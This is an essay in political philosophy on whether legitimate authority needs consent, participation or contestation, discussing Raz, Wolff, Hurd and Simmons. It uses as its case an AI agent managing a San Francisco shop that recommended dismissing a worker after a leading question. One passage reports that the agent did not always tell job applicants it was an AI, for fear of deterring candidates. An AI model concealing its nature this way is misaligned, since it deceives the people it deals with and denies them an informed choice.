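# Whether legitimate authority requires the consent or participation of those it binds

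## What authority is, and how an AI system can give a binding order

Authority is the standing to change what other people ought to do by telling them to do it. States claim it over citizens, employers over staff, and courts over litigants. Philosophers have long disagreed about what justifies it. Joseph Raz and his followers justify it mainly by how well people do when they obey. Others hold that people owe obedience only if they have agreed to it, and still others require a share in the decision or some way to challenge it. The dispute began with human rulers, but it now also applies to AI systems, because companies have begun to let them draw up rotas, approve spending and recommend dismissals.

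### The dismissal at Andon Market

One such system, Luna, manages Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. Luna is an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as email and a bank card, and it runs on Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how far AI agents can run businesses, leased the premises, gave Luna $100,000 and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, advertised the jobs, interviewed the applicants and picked the staff. Thirteen days in, Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that hiring and scheduling were among the things it controlled, and that it could "technically" fire employees.

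On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Claude, an AI system that had been put in charge of human workers, had fired one of them. Perrigo (2026) reported the case for TIME the same day in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. The worker had come late to 17 of 23 shifts.

The shop's logs, several of which are quoted in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human*, show much more human steering than the headlines suggest. Luna had written a staff handbook when the lab asked whether the store had any basic rules. Under its attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within thirty days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to reduced hours or dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook and excused the worker every time, even after the worker, alone on shift one Sunday, opened the shop 68 minutes late. The Next Web's *The AI store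 manager fired its first human* reports that Luna issued warnings and arranged training for months, which is hard to reconcile with Luna's remark in the logs that no formal step was on file.

Eventually the lab's staff told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning. It did not think the case had reached termination, but offered to go further if the staff saw cause. A staff member replied that several conversations about the lateness had already taken place offline, and asked Luna to think about whether the worker was the right fit. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, admitted to TIME that this was "a leading question", according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*. Luna recommended parting ways only after that question. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) recounts that Luna thought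 it best to deliver the news in a conversation, so a human had to do it. Staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Luna recommended a dismissal after prompting, and people dismissed the worker. Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay, and Petersson said the lab would have stepped in over an illegal or unethical decision. The lab also replayed the scenario with other AI models. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the most advanced models reached the same conclusion as Luna and weaker ones hesitated more. If the replay included the leading question, that agreement is poor evidence of what any of the models would decide without prompting.

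### Power, de facto authority and legitimate authority

Power, in the plain sense, is the ability to change what people do or what happens to them, and someone can have plenty of it without any authority. The Next Web mentions an AI agent in Australia that took a person off a gym's waiting list because the booking software allowed it. The agent changed a stranger's position without giving anyone an order.

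De facto authority takes more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) applies the term to a state that keeps public order and is generally obeyed because many of its subjects, or an important group such as officials, think it has the right to command. The same test works for a shop, and Luna's record on it is mixed. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna approved the worker's request to buy snacks on the company card, then reversed its decision, and the worker bought them anyway. A colleague told Pirate Wires that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" as a supervisor. But the people at Andon Labs treated Luna as the manager, sought its recommendation and acted on it. If Luna had any de facto authority, it depended much more on them than on the shop's workers, in the way that a weak government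 may depend on its civil servants.

Machines can also control what happens without anybody thinking they have a right to. The Conversation describes the older case of Ibrahim Diallo, who lost his job after a former manager failed to renew his contract in a new computer system and various automated systems acted on the lapse. Diallo's managers could neither explain nor overrule the dismissal. People complied because they had no alternative, whether or not they believed the software was entitled to decide, and this is closer to bare power than to de facto authority.

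Legitimate authority is authority that is morally justified. Social scientists in the tradition of Max Weber, however, often call a government legitimate when its citizens generally accept it. Philosophers would call such a government a de facto authority. If most warehouse workers said in a survey that they were content to take orders from an AI manager, the survey would show that the manager had de facto authority, but not whether the workers ought to obey it.

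### Advice, requests and orders

A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something. The Encyclopedia calls this theoretical authority, or authority about belief, and contrasts it with practical authority, whose directives are reasons to act. AI systems already have a fair amount of influence over belief, which is easy to mistake for practical authority. Drivers have good grounds to believe a program that is usually right about which route is quickest, but this does not give the program the standing to tell them where to drive.

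Both kinds appear at Andon Market. Luna's recommendation was advice that the lab was free to ignore. Once the lab adopted it, it became a decision that ended the worker's job. On the facts, though, Luna deferred to the staff, taking their word that the earlier conversations had happened and changing its view accordingly.

Advice, requests and orders are all ways to get someone to act. Advice points to reasons the person already has, as in "You should leave now, the traffic is bad." A request adds a reason, but the person can weigh it against others and decently refuse. Someone who gives an order means to settle the matter. Real messages mix the three. When the worker wrote to say they were leaving the shop during a shift, Luna answered "STOP, please do not leave" and explained that nobody else was working and that there were customers inside. The "please" belongs to a request and the explanation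 to advice. The message is still an order because Luna did not let the worker decide whether to stay.

An order also differs from advice in the kind of reason it gives. Suppose a legislature sets the speed limit on a highway at 55 miles an hour. If it has authority, drivers now have a reason to keep to 55. Had it chosen 60, they would have had the same sort of reason to keep to 60, even though the road and the cars were the same. The reason depends on who issued the directive and whether they did so in the proper form, so it applies to whichever limit they set. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent. By contrast, when an adviser names the wrong figure, the hearer has no reason to act on it beyond whatever trust the adviser has earned.

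Authorities need not demand a submissive frame of mind, though this can seem to follow from the philosophical anarchist Robert Paul Wolff's description of obedience as doing what someone tells you because he tells you to. A state requires only that drivers stay under the limit, whatever their motive; the claim concerns the reasons drivers have, not the thoughts that move them. An order that binds "whatever its content" also binds only within the limits of the authority that gives it. In the Encyclopedia's example, a workplace manager has authority only over what employees do at work. Her instruction can displace an employee's view that another method would be more efficient, but not the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral, because she has no authority to decide that.

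Requests also give content-independent reasons, so content-independence does not distinguish orders from requests. If a friend asks you for a lift to the station, the request gives you a reason to give the lift, and it would have done so if the friend had asked to go to the airport. Some theorists think an order is just a much weightier reason of this kind. Raz thinks an order replaces some of the reasons for and against an act instead of being weighed alongside them.

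### What a right to rule can mean

The Encyclopedia distinguishes three things people may mean when they ask whether an authority has a right to rule.

The weakest kind of authority is a permission, which an authority has when it is justified in issuing directives and enforcing them by force or penalty. The people it directs may still have no duty to obey, and perhaps no duty not to interfere.

A power to impose duties is stronger. The familiar model is promising, in which a person creates a duty for themselves by saying the right words. An authority with this power creates duties for other people, so the 55-mile limit gives drivers a moral duty to keep to 55 and a further duty not to obstruct its enforcement. Some writers accept only the duty not to obstruct. That duty can certainly exist without a duty to obey, since foreign governments ought not to interfere in the affairs of a legitimate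 state but have no duty to obey its laws.

An authority with a claim-right to rule has both the permission and the power, along with a claim to its subjects' obedience. On the usual understanding, a subject who disobeys wrongs the authority as well as acting wrongly. Several philosophers, including A. John Simmons and Thomas Christiano, regard this as a higher form of political relationship, in which rulers and subjects recognise one another as free and equal.

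These are easy to confuse, and an argument that succeeds for one may fail for another. Good results might well justify a company in letting software block fraudulent payments. It would take a further argument to show that customers have a duty to do what the software tells them, and another to show that they owe this duty to anybody.

### Consent, participation and contestation

Those who think good results are not enough for legitimate authority usually also require one of consent, participation or contestation. Consent is a voluntary act by which a person gives another a right or power over them. Participation is having a share in making the decision or rules that bind one. Contestation is being able to demand reasons for a directive and have it reviewed by someone with the power to change it. All three are procedural conditions, since they concern how a directive comes about or how people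 can challenge it, rather than how good it is.

Each of these questions would remain even if the Andon Market dismissal was reasonable. The staff took their jobs voluntarily, but The Next Web reports that Luna did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, because this might put off good candidates. Felix Carson, who works in the shop, told TIME that he found the arrangement disgusting and was there because he needed a job, according to Профиль's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian summary of the TIME report. Luna wrote the handbook on its own. The lab's staff reviewed the dismissal, but a review that the employer chooses to hold counts as contestation only if the worker could have insisted on one.

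### Three ways an order can bind

An AI system's order may be called binding in three senses. The first is that people will be penalized for ignoring it. A penalty gives them a reason of self-interest, as a robber's gun does, and the reason disappears with the threat. The second is that the order is valid under an institution's rules. An employment contract, a website's terms or a statute can provide that whatever comes from a certain source counts as an instruction. But institutions can have foolish or wicked rules, so validity alone does not determine what anyone morally ought to do. The third is that the order creates a new moral duty, which the person would have even if there were no penalty. Only an order that is binding in this third sense exercises legitimate authority, in the sense of a power to impose duties.

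Luna's message to the worker who was leaving the shop had the first two kinds of force, because Luna logged the departure as a serious performance issue that strengthened the case for dismissal, and the lab had made Luna the manager. Its moral force is harder to judge. A person alone in a shop full of customers probably ought not to walk out, even without a message from Luna. The cancelled snack run is a better test because buying snacks is harmless in itself, so if the worker did wrong there, it was because Luna had withdrawn its approval.

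Suppose an online marketplace's moderation software instructs a seller to remove a listing within a day or lose her account. The penalty is real, and the terms she accepted make the instruction valid, but the software has misclassified the listing, which is honest and lawful. Few people would say that she acts immorally by leaving it up and accepting the penalty. The marketplace might still be justified in running such a system despite its mistakes. It would then be permitted to enforce its instructions without having the power to impose duties.

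A citizen might face such an order on a highway where an AI system adjusts the speed limit to the traffic. A statute makes the number on the sign the legal limit, and cameras catch drivers who exceed it. Drivers quite plausibly have a moral duty to obey the limit, because others are pacing themselves by it and anyone who ignores it puts them at risk. It is less clear whether the driver is under the system's authority or the legislature's, and the same question arises in Luna's case.

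The remaining example reverses the relation, because the party on the receiving end gives the AI its instructions. A provider is the company that makes an AI model, an operator is a business that deploys the model, and a user is the person who deals with it. Suppose an operator sets up a customer-service assistant and instructs it to tell anyone who asks that they are talking to a human. The provider's rules forbid this, and the model refuses. Strictly speaking, the model has ordered nothing, but its refusal works as a veto because the operator cannot get what it asked for and has no ground for complaint under the contract. The refusal creates no new duty, since the operator already had a duty not to deceive its customers. Where a provider's rule is more arbitrary, such as a ban on some harmless subject, any duty to respect it would have to come from the operator's agreement to the terms.

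Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave in a document it calls a constitution. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Petersson complained that the document contains nothing about AI systems as employers of humans. If he is right, it can stop Claude from carrying out some of an operator's instructions but gives no specific guidance on the orders Claude may give the operator's staff.

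## The service conception: authority justified by helping people act on their own reasons

Someone might argue that Luna, being a machine, could not bind the staff of Andon Market. Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, defends a broader doubt that would also apply to every human manager, judge and parliament. Joseph Raz's theory of authority is the best-known attempt to answer this doubt.

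### The duty to decide for oneself

Wolff starts from the premise, which most people accept, that adults are responsible for what they do. A responsible person tries to find out what she ought to do by gathering facts, examining her motives and predicting results, and she makes the final decision herself. Wolff calls this autonomy. An autonomous person can learn from others, but only by checking their reasoning, as one mathematician checks another's proof, and not by accepting their word, as people accept an explorer's reports of places they cannot see.

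An autonomous person may do what someone tells her, so long as she does not do it because he told her. But an authority claims a right to have people do things because it told them to. A subject who acts on a command because she has examined it and found it sensible is agreeing with it, not obeying it. If everyone has a continuing duty to be autonomous, no state has a right to anyone's obedience.

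On a sinking ship, Wolff would still follow the captain's orders about the lifeboats, because everyone else was following them and confusion would get people killed. He would do the same if a passenger had started shouting orders and people happened to listen. He would treat the orders, like the slope of the deck, as facts about his situation, and neither the captain nor the passenger would have authority over him.

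The doctor is a harder case for Wolff. He grants that a patient who commits himself to whatever treatment his doctor prescribes gives up part of his autonomy, and that this is sometimes reasonable. He even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to. This is a large concession, because if patients do nothing wrong when they defer to doctors, the duty to decide for oneself has exceptions, and anyone who defends that duty has to explain why deferring to the state could never be one of them.

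In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks whether anything could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". Gur (2024) points out in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* that Raz answers the anarchist on the anarchist's own terms. Raz denies that authority has to conflict with autonomy, without claiming that autonomy matters less than Wolff thought. His argument depends on an account of how an order affects a person's reasons.

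### An order to wash the dishes

In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Hershovitz (2003) uses the example of Mary, who tells her son Patrick to wash the dishes. Patrick already has reasons on both sides, since the dishes are dirty and a friend wants to play tennis. Raz calls these first-order reasons, meaning reasons for or against doing something. A request from Mary would add another first-order reason, but she intends her order to exclude the tennis game as a reason for leaving the dishes.

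An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act for certain other reasons. If Mary has the authority to order Patrick to wash the dishes, her order is both a first-order reason for him to wash them and an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the reasons he already had. Raz first called this combination a protected reason and later a preemptive one.

Excluding a reason only bars Patrick from acting on it, so he may still think about tennis the whole time he is at the sink. On Raz's account, an order excludes only the reasons on which the authority was able to base its decision, whichever side they favour. Mary could take the tennis into account when she decided, so her order replaces it. If Patrick then cuts his hand badly on a broken glass, he has a new reason to stop, and it would be odd to read her order as excluding that.

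A person conforms with a reason if she does what it requires, and complies with it if she does so for that reason. Dirty dishes, for example, are a reason for Patrick to wash up. If he washes up because his mother told him to, he conforms with that reason but does not comply with it.

### The three theses

Raz set out the service conception most fully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), as three connected theses.

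Raz's normal justification thesis is the test of whether someone has authority. In the normal case, A has authority over B if B is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to B (other than the directive itself) by accepting A's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to act on those reasons directly. By Raz's own definitions, though, "comply" should be "conform". Hershovitz explains that someone who follows an order acts on the order, so she can at most conform with the reasons behind it. On the corrected version, an authority succeeds when its subjects do the right things, whatever their motive.

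The word "normal" leaves room for other ways to justify authority, though Raz thinks this is the most important one. "Likely" means that an authority is tested on its general record, so a single bad order does not make it fail. The reasons that count are those that actually apply to the person, which need not match her wishes or interests. A taxpayer may have a moral reason to support hospitals he will never use. Similarly, Quigley (2023) notes in *Against Deference to Authority* that a regime that efficiently coordinates willing citizens in pursuing evil ends gets no authority from its efficiency, because the citizens had no good reason to pursue those ends.

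The service conception is more demanding for employers than it may look. A shop assistant has reasons to serve customers, to earn her wage and to do the job she took on, but she does not automatically share the owner's reason to make as much money as possible. An AI manager that raised profits by cutting rest breaks might serve the owner very well, but that alone would give it no authority over her.

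According to the dependence thesis, authorities should base their directives on "reasons which already independently apply to the subjects" and bear on what the subjects should do in the circumstances. Mary should decide about the dishes by considering such things as the state of the kitchen and Patrick's plans, not whether she enjoys giving orders.

According to the preemption thesis, an authority's directive is a reason to act "which is not to be added to all other relevant reasons", but excludes some of them and takes their place. This applies only to legitimate authorities, since a directive from anyone else may be no reason at all. Similarly, once a court has given a binding judgment, the parties can no longer rely on the original claim, because the judgment has replaced it. Raz thinks the preemption thesis follows from the other two. If Mary's order already takes the dirty dishes into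 account, Patrick counts the same reason twice when he adds her order to the fact that the dishes are dirty.

Raz calls his theory the service conception because, in it, an authority serves its subjects by mediating between them and their reasons. He also holds that legitimacy includes a duty to obey, so the theory is meant to explain the power to impose duties.

### Expertise, bias and coordination

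Hershovitz illustrates the normal justification thesis with medical cases. Andy is ill and knows nothing about medicine. Eboo is a doctor, so Andy is more likely to take the right drug if he follows Eboo's orders than if he chooses for himself. Eboo therefore has authority over him about what to take. Dave is also ill, but he is a doctor, so his mother, who likes to dispense folk remedies, has no such authority over him.

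Suppose instead that Eboo treats Dave, who knows slightly more about the illness. Eboo may still have authority over Dave, because Dave is frightened and Eboo can judge the matter without that bias. Knowing more is thus only one way to pass the test, and people who know more than their superiors may still be subject to their authority.

An authority can also pass this test without special knowledge. Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, and it hardly matters which. A body that can choose a side and get most people to keep to it helps every driver do what she already had reason to do, which is drive where the others drive. Its choice also changes what people ought to do. If it chooses the left, drivers now have a reason to prefer the left that they didn't have before. So the dependence thesis does not limit authorities to telling people to do what they should have done anyway.

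The need for coordination also brings Raz close to Wolff's position in the example of the sinking ship. Both would get into the lifeboat on the captain's order, and both would follow a passenger whom the crowd had begun to obey. They differ over what to call this and how much each passenger must still decide for himself. Wolff's passenger treats each order as a new fact and decides each time whether to follow it. On Raz's view, a passenger who sees that the captain can get people off the ship should stop reconsidering which boat to board. With several hundred people aboard, Raz's approach seems likely to save more of them than having each person reconsider every order.

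Authority therefore varies from person to person. Raz's example, which Quigley reports, is a pharmacologist who need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe for her to take but has no comparable advantage on most other subjects. The same statute may bind her neighbour but not her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with what states claim. On Raz's reading, a state claims that its laws preempt all its citizens' reasons except where the law provides otherwise. Hardly any state could justify so broad a claim by Raz's test. Raz rejects the argument that legitimate authority is impossible but doubts that anyone has a duty to obey the law as a whole, so Gur counts him as a kind of moderate anarchist.

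### A hundred decisions

People can make better decisions by letting an order replace their own judgement. Suppose a warehouse worker has to decide whether to open each of 100 returned parcels for inspection. A software system gives her an instruction for each parcel, and she also forms her own opinion. Later checks show that both were right about 62 parcels, only the system about 23, only the worker about 8, and neither about 7. The system was therefore right about 85 parcels and the worker about 70.

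The worker and the system disagreed about 31 parcels. Because the question was yes-or-no, exactly one of them was right each time, the worker in 8 cases and the system in 23. If she follows the system only when she agrees with it, she overrides it in all 31 cases. Compared with always following it, she gains 8 correct answers and loses 23, so she ends up with 70, as she would without the system. Anyone who accepts only what they can see to be correct faces this problem, at least when instructions come without arguments they can check.

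She might compromise by giving the system's view some extra weight without letting it settle the matter. Suppose she gives way in 15 of the disagreements and overrides the system in the other 16, but is no better than before at telling when it is wrong, so she is right in 4 of the 16. Her score is 85 − 12 + 4, or 77, which is better than 70 but worse than simple obedience. Raz makes the same point in a passage that Quigley quotes. When the extra weight leads someone to side with the authority, his error rate falls to the authority's, but when he still contradicts it, he errs as often as before.

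But Raz assumes there that he has no other relevant information, and the worker may have some. Suppose she overrides the system only in 10 cases where she feels sure, and is right in 6 of them. She gains 6, loses 4 and scores 87, which is better than either she or the system does alone. Overriding improves the score whenever she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it. Her confident overrides narrowly meet that condition, but her ordinary disagreements, in which she is right 8 times out of 31, do not.

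Raz has two ways to reconcile this with preemption. He allows that extra information may show that the authority lacks authority over some part of its field, as with the pharmacologist. He also allows that clearly mistaken orders may not exclude any reasons. Clear mistakes, in his sense, differ from serious ones, which the worker could identify only by redoing the reasoning that she does worse than the system. She can see a clear mistake without redoing that reasoning, as when the system tells her to leave a box sealed while liquid is running out of it.

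Feeling sure is a poor substitute for this kind of clarity. Suppose three of her six successful overrides involved mistakes as plain as the leaking box. If she had overridden the system only in those three cases, she would have scored 88. In the other seven cases where she felt sure, she was right three times and wrong four, so those overrides lowered her score by a point.

The sums also treat every parcel as equally important. If one of the four she wrongly refused to open contained a damaged battery that later caught fire, her 87 might be a worse record than the system's 85. Raz's test concerns how well a person conforms with her reasons, and some reasons weigh far more than others, so a count of right answers can only approximate it.

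### Matters where deciding for oneself comes first

Now suppose the same figures applied to a program that chose whom its users should marry. It picks a suitable partner 85 times in 100, while users choosing for themselves do so 70 times. Few people would conclude that the users had a duty to marry as instructed.

Raz's theory does not commit him to that conclusion, because it includes an independence condition. Making better decisions gives someone authority only on matters where deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself. Which parcels to open is plausibly such a matter, but the choice of a spouse, a friend or a career plausibly is not, since these choices are valuable partly because they are one's own.

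Here Raz concedes a good deal to the anarchist. In some areas of life, Wolff is right that the autonomous person takes advice and then makes the final decision. Gur argues that the tension between authority and autonomy remains outside those areas too, because even if the theory succeeds, it does so by letting one aspect of a person's autonomy give way to another. This seems right. The warehouse worker who obeys uses her judgement when she decides to rely on the system, but she then uses little of it for the next hundred parcels.

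The independence condition limits which matters an authority may decide, but it doesn't give people a say in how the authority decides them. If you should settle a matter for yourself, such as whom to marry, a fair vote among your neighbours has no more authority over it than a program's instruction. People who accept Raz's theory may still disagree about whether a hospital's software can have authority over how a nurse talks to a dying patient, and they couldn't settle that disagreement by counting correct answers.

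### Is it irrational to set reasons aside?

On a common view, the most basic rule of practical reasoning is to do whatever the balance of reasons favours. Hurd argues in *Challenging Authority* that authority as Raz describes it requires people to break this rule. Her example is a driver who stops at a red light on a deserted boulevard at two in the morning on a clear night. If the light is a genuine command, the driver must wait even though every reason she can see favours driving on. For Hurd, acting against one's own view of the reasons merely because one has been told to is practically what irrationality means.

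Raz replies that the balance of first-order reasons does not settle what a person ought to do, all things considered, because there may also be reasons not to act on that balance. His best-known example is Ann. *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (Himma 2024) presents her case at length. After a long and upsetting day, Ann is offered a complicated investment by a friend, and the offer closes at midnight. Her friend objects that refusing to consider the offer amounts to rejecting it. Ann agrees, and says that she is rejecting it because she cannot trust her judgement that evening, whatever the merits of the deal. She seems rational, yet she is declining to act on the merits as she sees them.

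Hurd answers that Ann's tiredness is a reason for belief, because it is evidence that she may have misjudged the merits. Once she allows for this, she is acting on the balance of reasons after all. Himma reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that, whatever Ann decides, we can describe her decision just as well as the outcome of weighing ordinary reasons, so we never need exclusionary reasons to explain it. He adds that people hardly recognise such reasons in ordinary speech, as Raz admits, which would be strange if rational people needed them.

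Promises look like better examples for Raz. Hurd discusses a man who promises his sister that he will look after their mother while the sister is on holiday, but tires of it within days and hires a companion instead. Many people would say that the promise ruled out his boredom as a reason to hire one. But Hurd doubts that it is rational to be bound in this way, whether by promises or by laws, so the example can only persuade people who already think it is.

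The parcel example helps show how much of this objection survives. When the worker disagrees with the system, she can reason that it has been right in 23 of 31 such cases, or about three in four. She should therefore believe that it is probably right this time and act accordingly. She then follows an instruction against her own first view without being irrational. Hurd can accept all of this. She and Himma dispute whether the worker needs a special kind of reason to act this way.

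This matters because if the instruction is only evidence about what the worker should do anyway, the system is an authority about belief, and good evidence creates no duty to obey the person who supplies it. Raz's position is stronger on coordination. Before the legislature chose a side of the road, there was no correct side for its directive to be evidence of. Even there, as Quigley observes, each driver can reason in ordinary terms, by estimating what the others will do. The objection thus leaves the normal justification thesis intact as a test of when it makes sense to follow someone, but seriously challenges the further claim that whoever passes the test can impose duties.

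Quigley accepts Raz's standard for the sake of argument, but suggests that exclusion may not be the attitude to the law that best helps people conform with their reasons. Suppose that during a pandemic a government sensibly divides its territory into districts and forbids travel between them. A resident near a boundary has an ill relative a few streets away, in the next district, who cannot get proper care. The resident knows no more about epidemics than anyone else, and the rule is a good one, since the boundary had to run somewhere. But she knows about her relative's situation, which the people who drew the boundary did not, and she surely ought to go.

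If the relative lives a few streets away, Raz might call the case so clear that it needs no deliberation. If the journey takes a day, with petrol stations and a hotel on the way, the resident has to think it through and then be free to act on her conclusion. A second example is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's early guidance on face masks in 2020, which treated masks as useful for medical staff but not for the general public. Anyone could see that this was inconsistent, even without medical training. But the guidance was largely advice, so the travel ban is the better test of a theory about orders.

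Raz says that people should inquire further when the stakes are high, including into whether an authority is legitimate. Quigley thinks this undermines Raz's account, because if people may examine every important order on its merits, exclusion applies only to trivial orders. Quigley proposes replacing exclusion with a habit of obedience, which people follow without reflection until something unusual stops them, as a commuter takes the usual route until she sees roadworks. They then consider everything, and disobey only if they are well over half sure, perhaps 75 per cent rather than 51.

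Whether this works better than exclusion depends on how well people can tell when to stop deferring, which varies by person and job. The warehouse worker was right six of the ten times she felt sure. If she reopened the question whenever an instruction struck her as odd, and that reaction were no more reliable than her ordinary opinion, she would fall back towards 70. A colleague who was better at spotting the system's errors would do well to adopt the habit, but Raz's stricter attitude is safer for someone who is usually wrong about when she knows better. Both sides judge an attitude to authority by how well people act when they adopt it, so neither has yet given a reason to ask how the orders came about.

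### Good orders without consent, a vote or an appeal

None of the three theses addresses how an authority got its position or how it reaches its decisions. The dependence thesis comes nearest, since it specifies which reasons authorities should consider, but it does not require them to consult anybody. Hershovitz remarks that it makes no difference to him whether his doctor has read all the relevant literature or asked an expert, as long as she makes the best possible decisions about his care. Raz's test applies the same standard to every authority.

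Procedures can still matter to the test indirectly. If the warehouse lets workers appeal to a supervisor, and she corrects three of the system's errors without adding any, the score rises from 85 to 88 and the case for following the instructions gets stronger. If she approves every instruction, the appeal adds nothing, and if she introduces more errors than she removes, the workers would conform better with their reasons without it. The same test applies to a staff vote on when to open parcels, which helps if the staff know things that the software's designers do not. How a decision was reached can also be evidence of its quality, for instance when the method is known to remove a bias.

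Consent does not have even this indirect role in the example, because whether the worker signed a form would not affect which parcels the system gets right. Raz does give consent some role, but he holds that it can bind people to a political authority only if that authority already passes an independent test.

Many readers think this is too little to justify authority. Raz discusses the objection that political authority presupposes a special bond between rulers and ruled, which consent or membership of a community might supply. Critics such as Stephen Darwall and Thomas Christiano have described people who would do better by following someone with no right to command them. If the system reliably outperforms the warehouse worker at a task where getting it right matters more than choosing for herself, and she can know this, then on Raz's account she has a duty to follow its instructions, even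 though nobody asked her whether she wanted it, let her help design it or gave her anyone to complain to.

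## Consent: no one is bound without agreeing

According to the consent theory of authority, the warehouse worker has no duty to obey the parcel system until she agrees to. She may be foolish to ignore a program that gets fifteen more parcels right in every hundred than she does, but its record gives it no authority over her, because only she can grant that authority. John Locke gave the theory its classic statement in the late seventeenth century, and A. John Simmons is its leading modern defender.

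### Natural freedom

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, interprets the old claim that people are born free as a claim that they have a right to natural freedom. This is the right to act as one chooses within the limits of the duties adults have whether or not they agreed to them, such as the duty not to assault each other. But a duty to do what a particular person says must be explained by a special relationship or transaction, and consent theorists hold that people can enter into one only through a voluntary act.

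Before the seventeenth century most Europeans accepted St Paul's teaching that God appoints rulers, so whoever resists a ruler resists God. On that view, nothing a king or his subjects did could affect his authority. Consent theory developed in opposition to this view, during a period of unrest and rebellion.

If people are equals, nobody starts out with the power to change another adult's duties by giving orders, so anyone who has that power must have acquired it. Being wise is not enough to acquire it, since wise people are not the natural masters of everyone else. But if the subject grants the power herself, her subjection is an exercise of her freedom and no longer conflicts with it.

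Consent theorists can also explain why people have a duty to obey, a question that gave Raz trouble. His critics granted that it often makes sense to follow a reliable authority, but asked why this should create a duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consent creates a duty much as a promise does. It goes further than most promises, because the person who consents gives someone else the power to add new duties later. But Locke thought nobody could authorise a government to destroy, enslave or deliberately impoverish its subjects.

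Some early writers, such as the theologian Richard Hooker, thought that the founders of a political community could consent on behalf of everyone who came after them. Simmons replies that one person can bind another only with that person's authorisation, which the unborn cannot give. Each citizen must therefore consent in person or through an agent, and must give a clear sign of consent, knowing what it means.

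### Benefits and imaginary agreements

A state may be very good for people who never agreed to it. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) separates the question of whether the state is justified from the question of whether a particular state is legitimate, which most philosophers treat as one. Justifying the state means showing, against the anarchist, that some achievable kind of state is morally acceptable and better than having none. Such an argument will reassure people who chose to live in that kind of state that they chose well. But most people never chose, and legitimacy, as Simmons uses the word, depends on how a state has actually dealt with each of them.

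Simmons illustrates the gap between justification and legitimacy with Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects everybody and redistributes nothing. If a group imposes such a state on a population by force, the state may do everything a minimal state should, yet it has no better right to enforce justice than any group of its subjects. In 1979, Simmons had written that it would be foolish to call a perfect government illegitimate simply because no contract had founded it. His later distinction accommodates this thought, since a perfect government could be fully justified and still lack legitimacy over those who had not consented.

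Amnesty International does a great deal of good, and a person may have excellent reasons to support it, but it has no right to charge her membership dues if she has not joined. Simmons thinks a just state is in the same position, because it is one of many institutions worth supporting, and its merits do not explain why she must support this one in particular by obeying it.

The natural reply is that people who live under a state, unlike strangers to Amnesty, take its benefits and should do their share in return. Nozick imagined neighbours who run a public entertainment system and take turns at the microphone. Someone who has enjoyed listening from her window does not seem to owe them a day's work. Defenders of the principle of fairness answer that music is trivial, whereas people cannot live decently without security and law, so they owe a contribution to these whether or not they accepted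 them. This is a good answer, but it supports less than a duty to obey. A tax law may demand more or less than someone's fair share, and fairness alone would require her to pay that share rather than the amount demanded.

Hypothetical agreement is no closer to consent than benefit is. If someone shows that the warehouse worker would have agreed to obey the system had she seen its figures and thought clearly, they have indirectly praised the figures, but she has not done anything. Ward, in *Voting and Consent*, observes that a person might hypothetically consent in this sense while loudly refusing, and that if hypothetical consent binds her, it does so for a reason unrelated to consent.

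### Silence, and staying where one is

Hardly anyone apart from naturalised citizens has ever told a state that they agree to obey it. Locke therefore appealed to tacit consent, which people give without words. For example, when a board's chairman proposes a date for the next meeting, asks for objections and hears none, the members have tacitly agreed to it.

Simmons accepts the example and explains why the members' silence counts as consent. Everyone in the room understands that silence will be taken as agreement, and the members know when the chance to object will end. Objecting is easy and does them no serious harm. IAPSS's *Tacit Consent, Individual Will and Political Obligation* repeats his wording of several of these conditions and rightly calls them a high standard. In Simmons's own example of a failure, which appears in *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*,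 board members can object only by cutting off an arm at the elbow, so their silence would not show that they agree to the date.

Staying in a country might be like staying silent at the meeting. Someone who lives there by choice enjoys the protection of its laws, and she knows, or should know, that this protection depends on general obedience and that her neighbours expect hers. Perhaps they can fairly take her presence as a commitment. David Hume disagreed, comparing her to a man whom others have carried aboard a ship against his will. The man can obey the captain or jump into a stormy sea, and nobody would conclude from his staying on deck that he had accepted the captain's authority. Hume also argued that if people ought to obey because society needs them to, that need is the reason, and appealing to consent adds nothing.

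Harry Beran and others reply that bad alternatives do not usually cancel an agreement. People buy health insurance because they dread being ill without it, and they still owe the premiums. Soldiers who surrender to save their lives are bound by the terms. These examples are convincing, but both involve express agreement. In Hume's example, the only evidence of agreement is that the man has not left the ship, and being at sea fully explains why he stays. The difficulty of leaving therefore matters more when consent is tacit, because it makes silence harder to interpret as well as less free. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke by treating tacit consent as a presumption of actual consent that evidence can rebut. On this reading, great difficulty in leaving should often be enough to rebut it.

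Lea Brilmayer raises a different problem by changing the story of the board. In her version, a window washer swings in, proposes a date and asks for objections. The board ignores him, and no one has agreed to anything. In the original story, the members' silence counted as consent because the chairman already had the standing to put proposals to them. A state that tells people to obey or leave likewise assumes that it already has the right to set terms in the territory, but their consent was supposed to establish that right.

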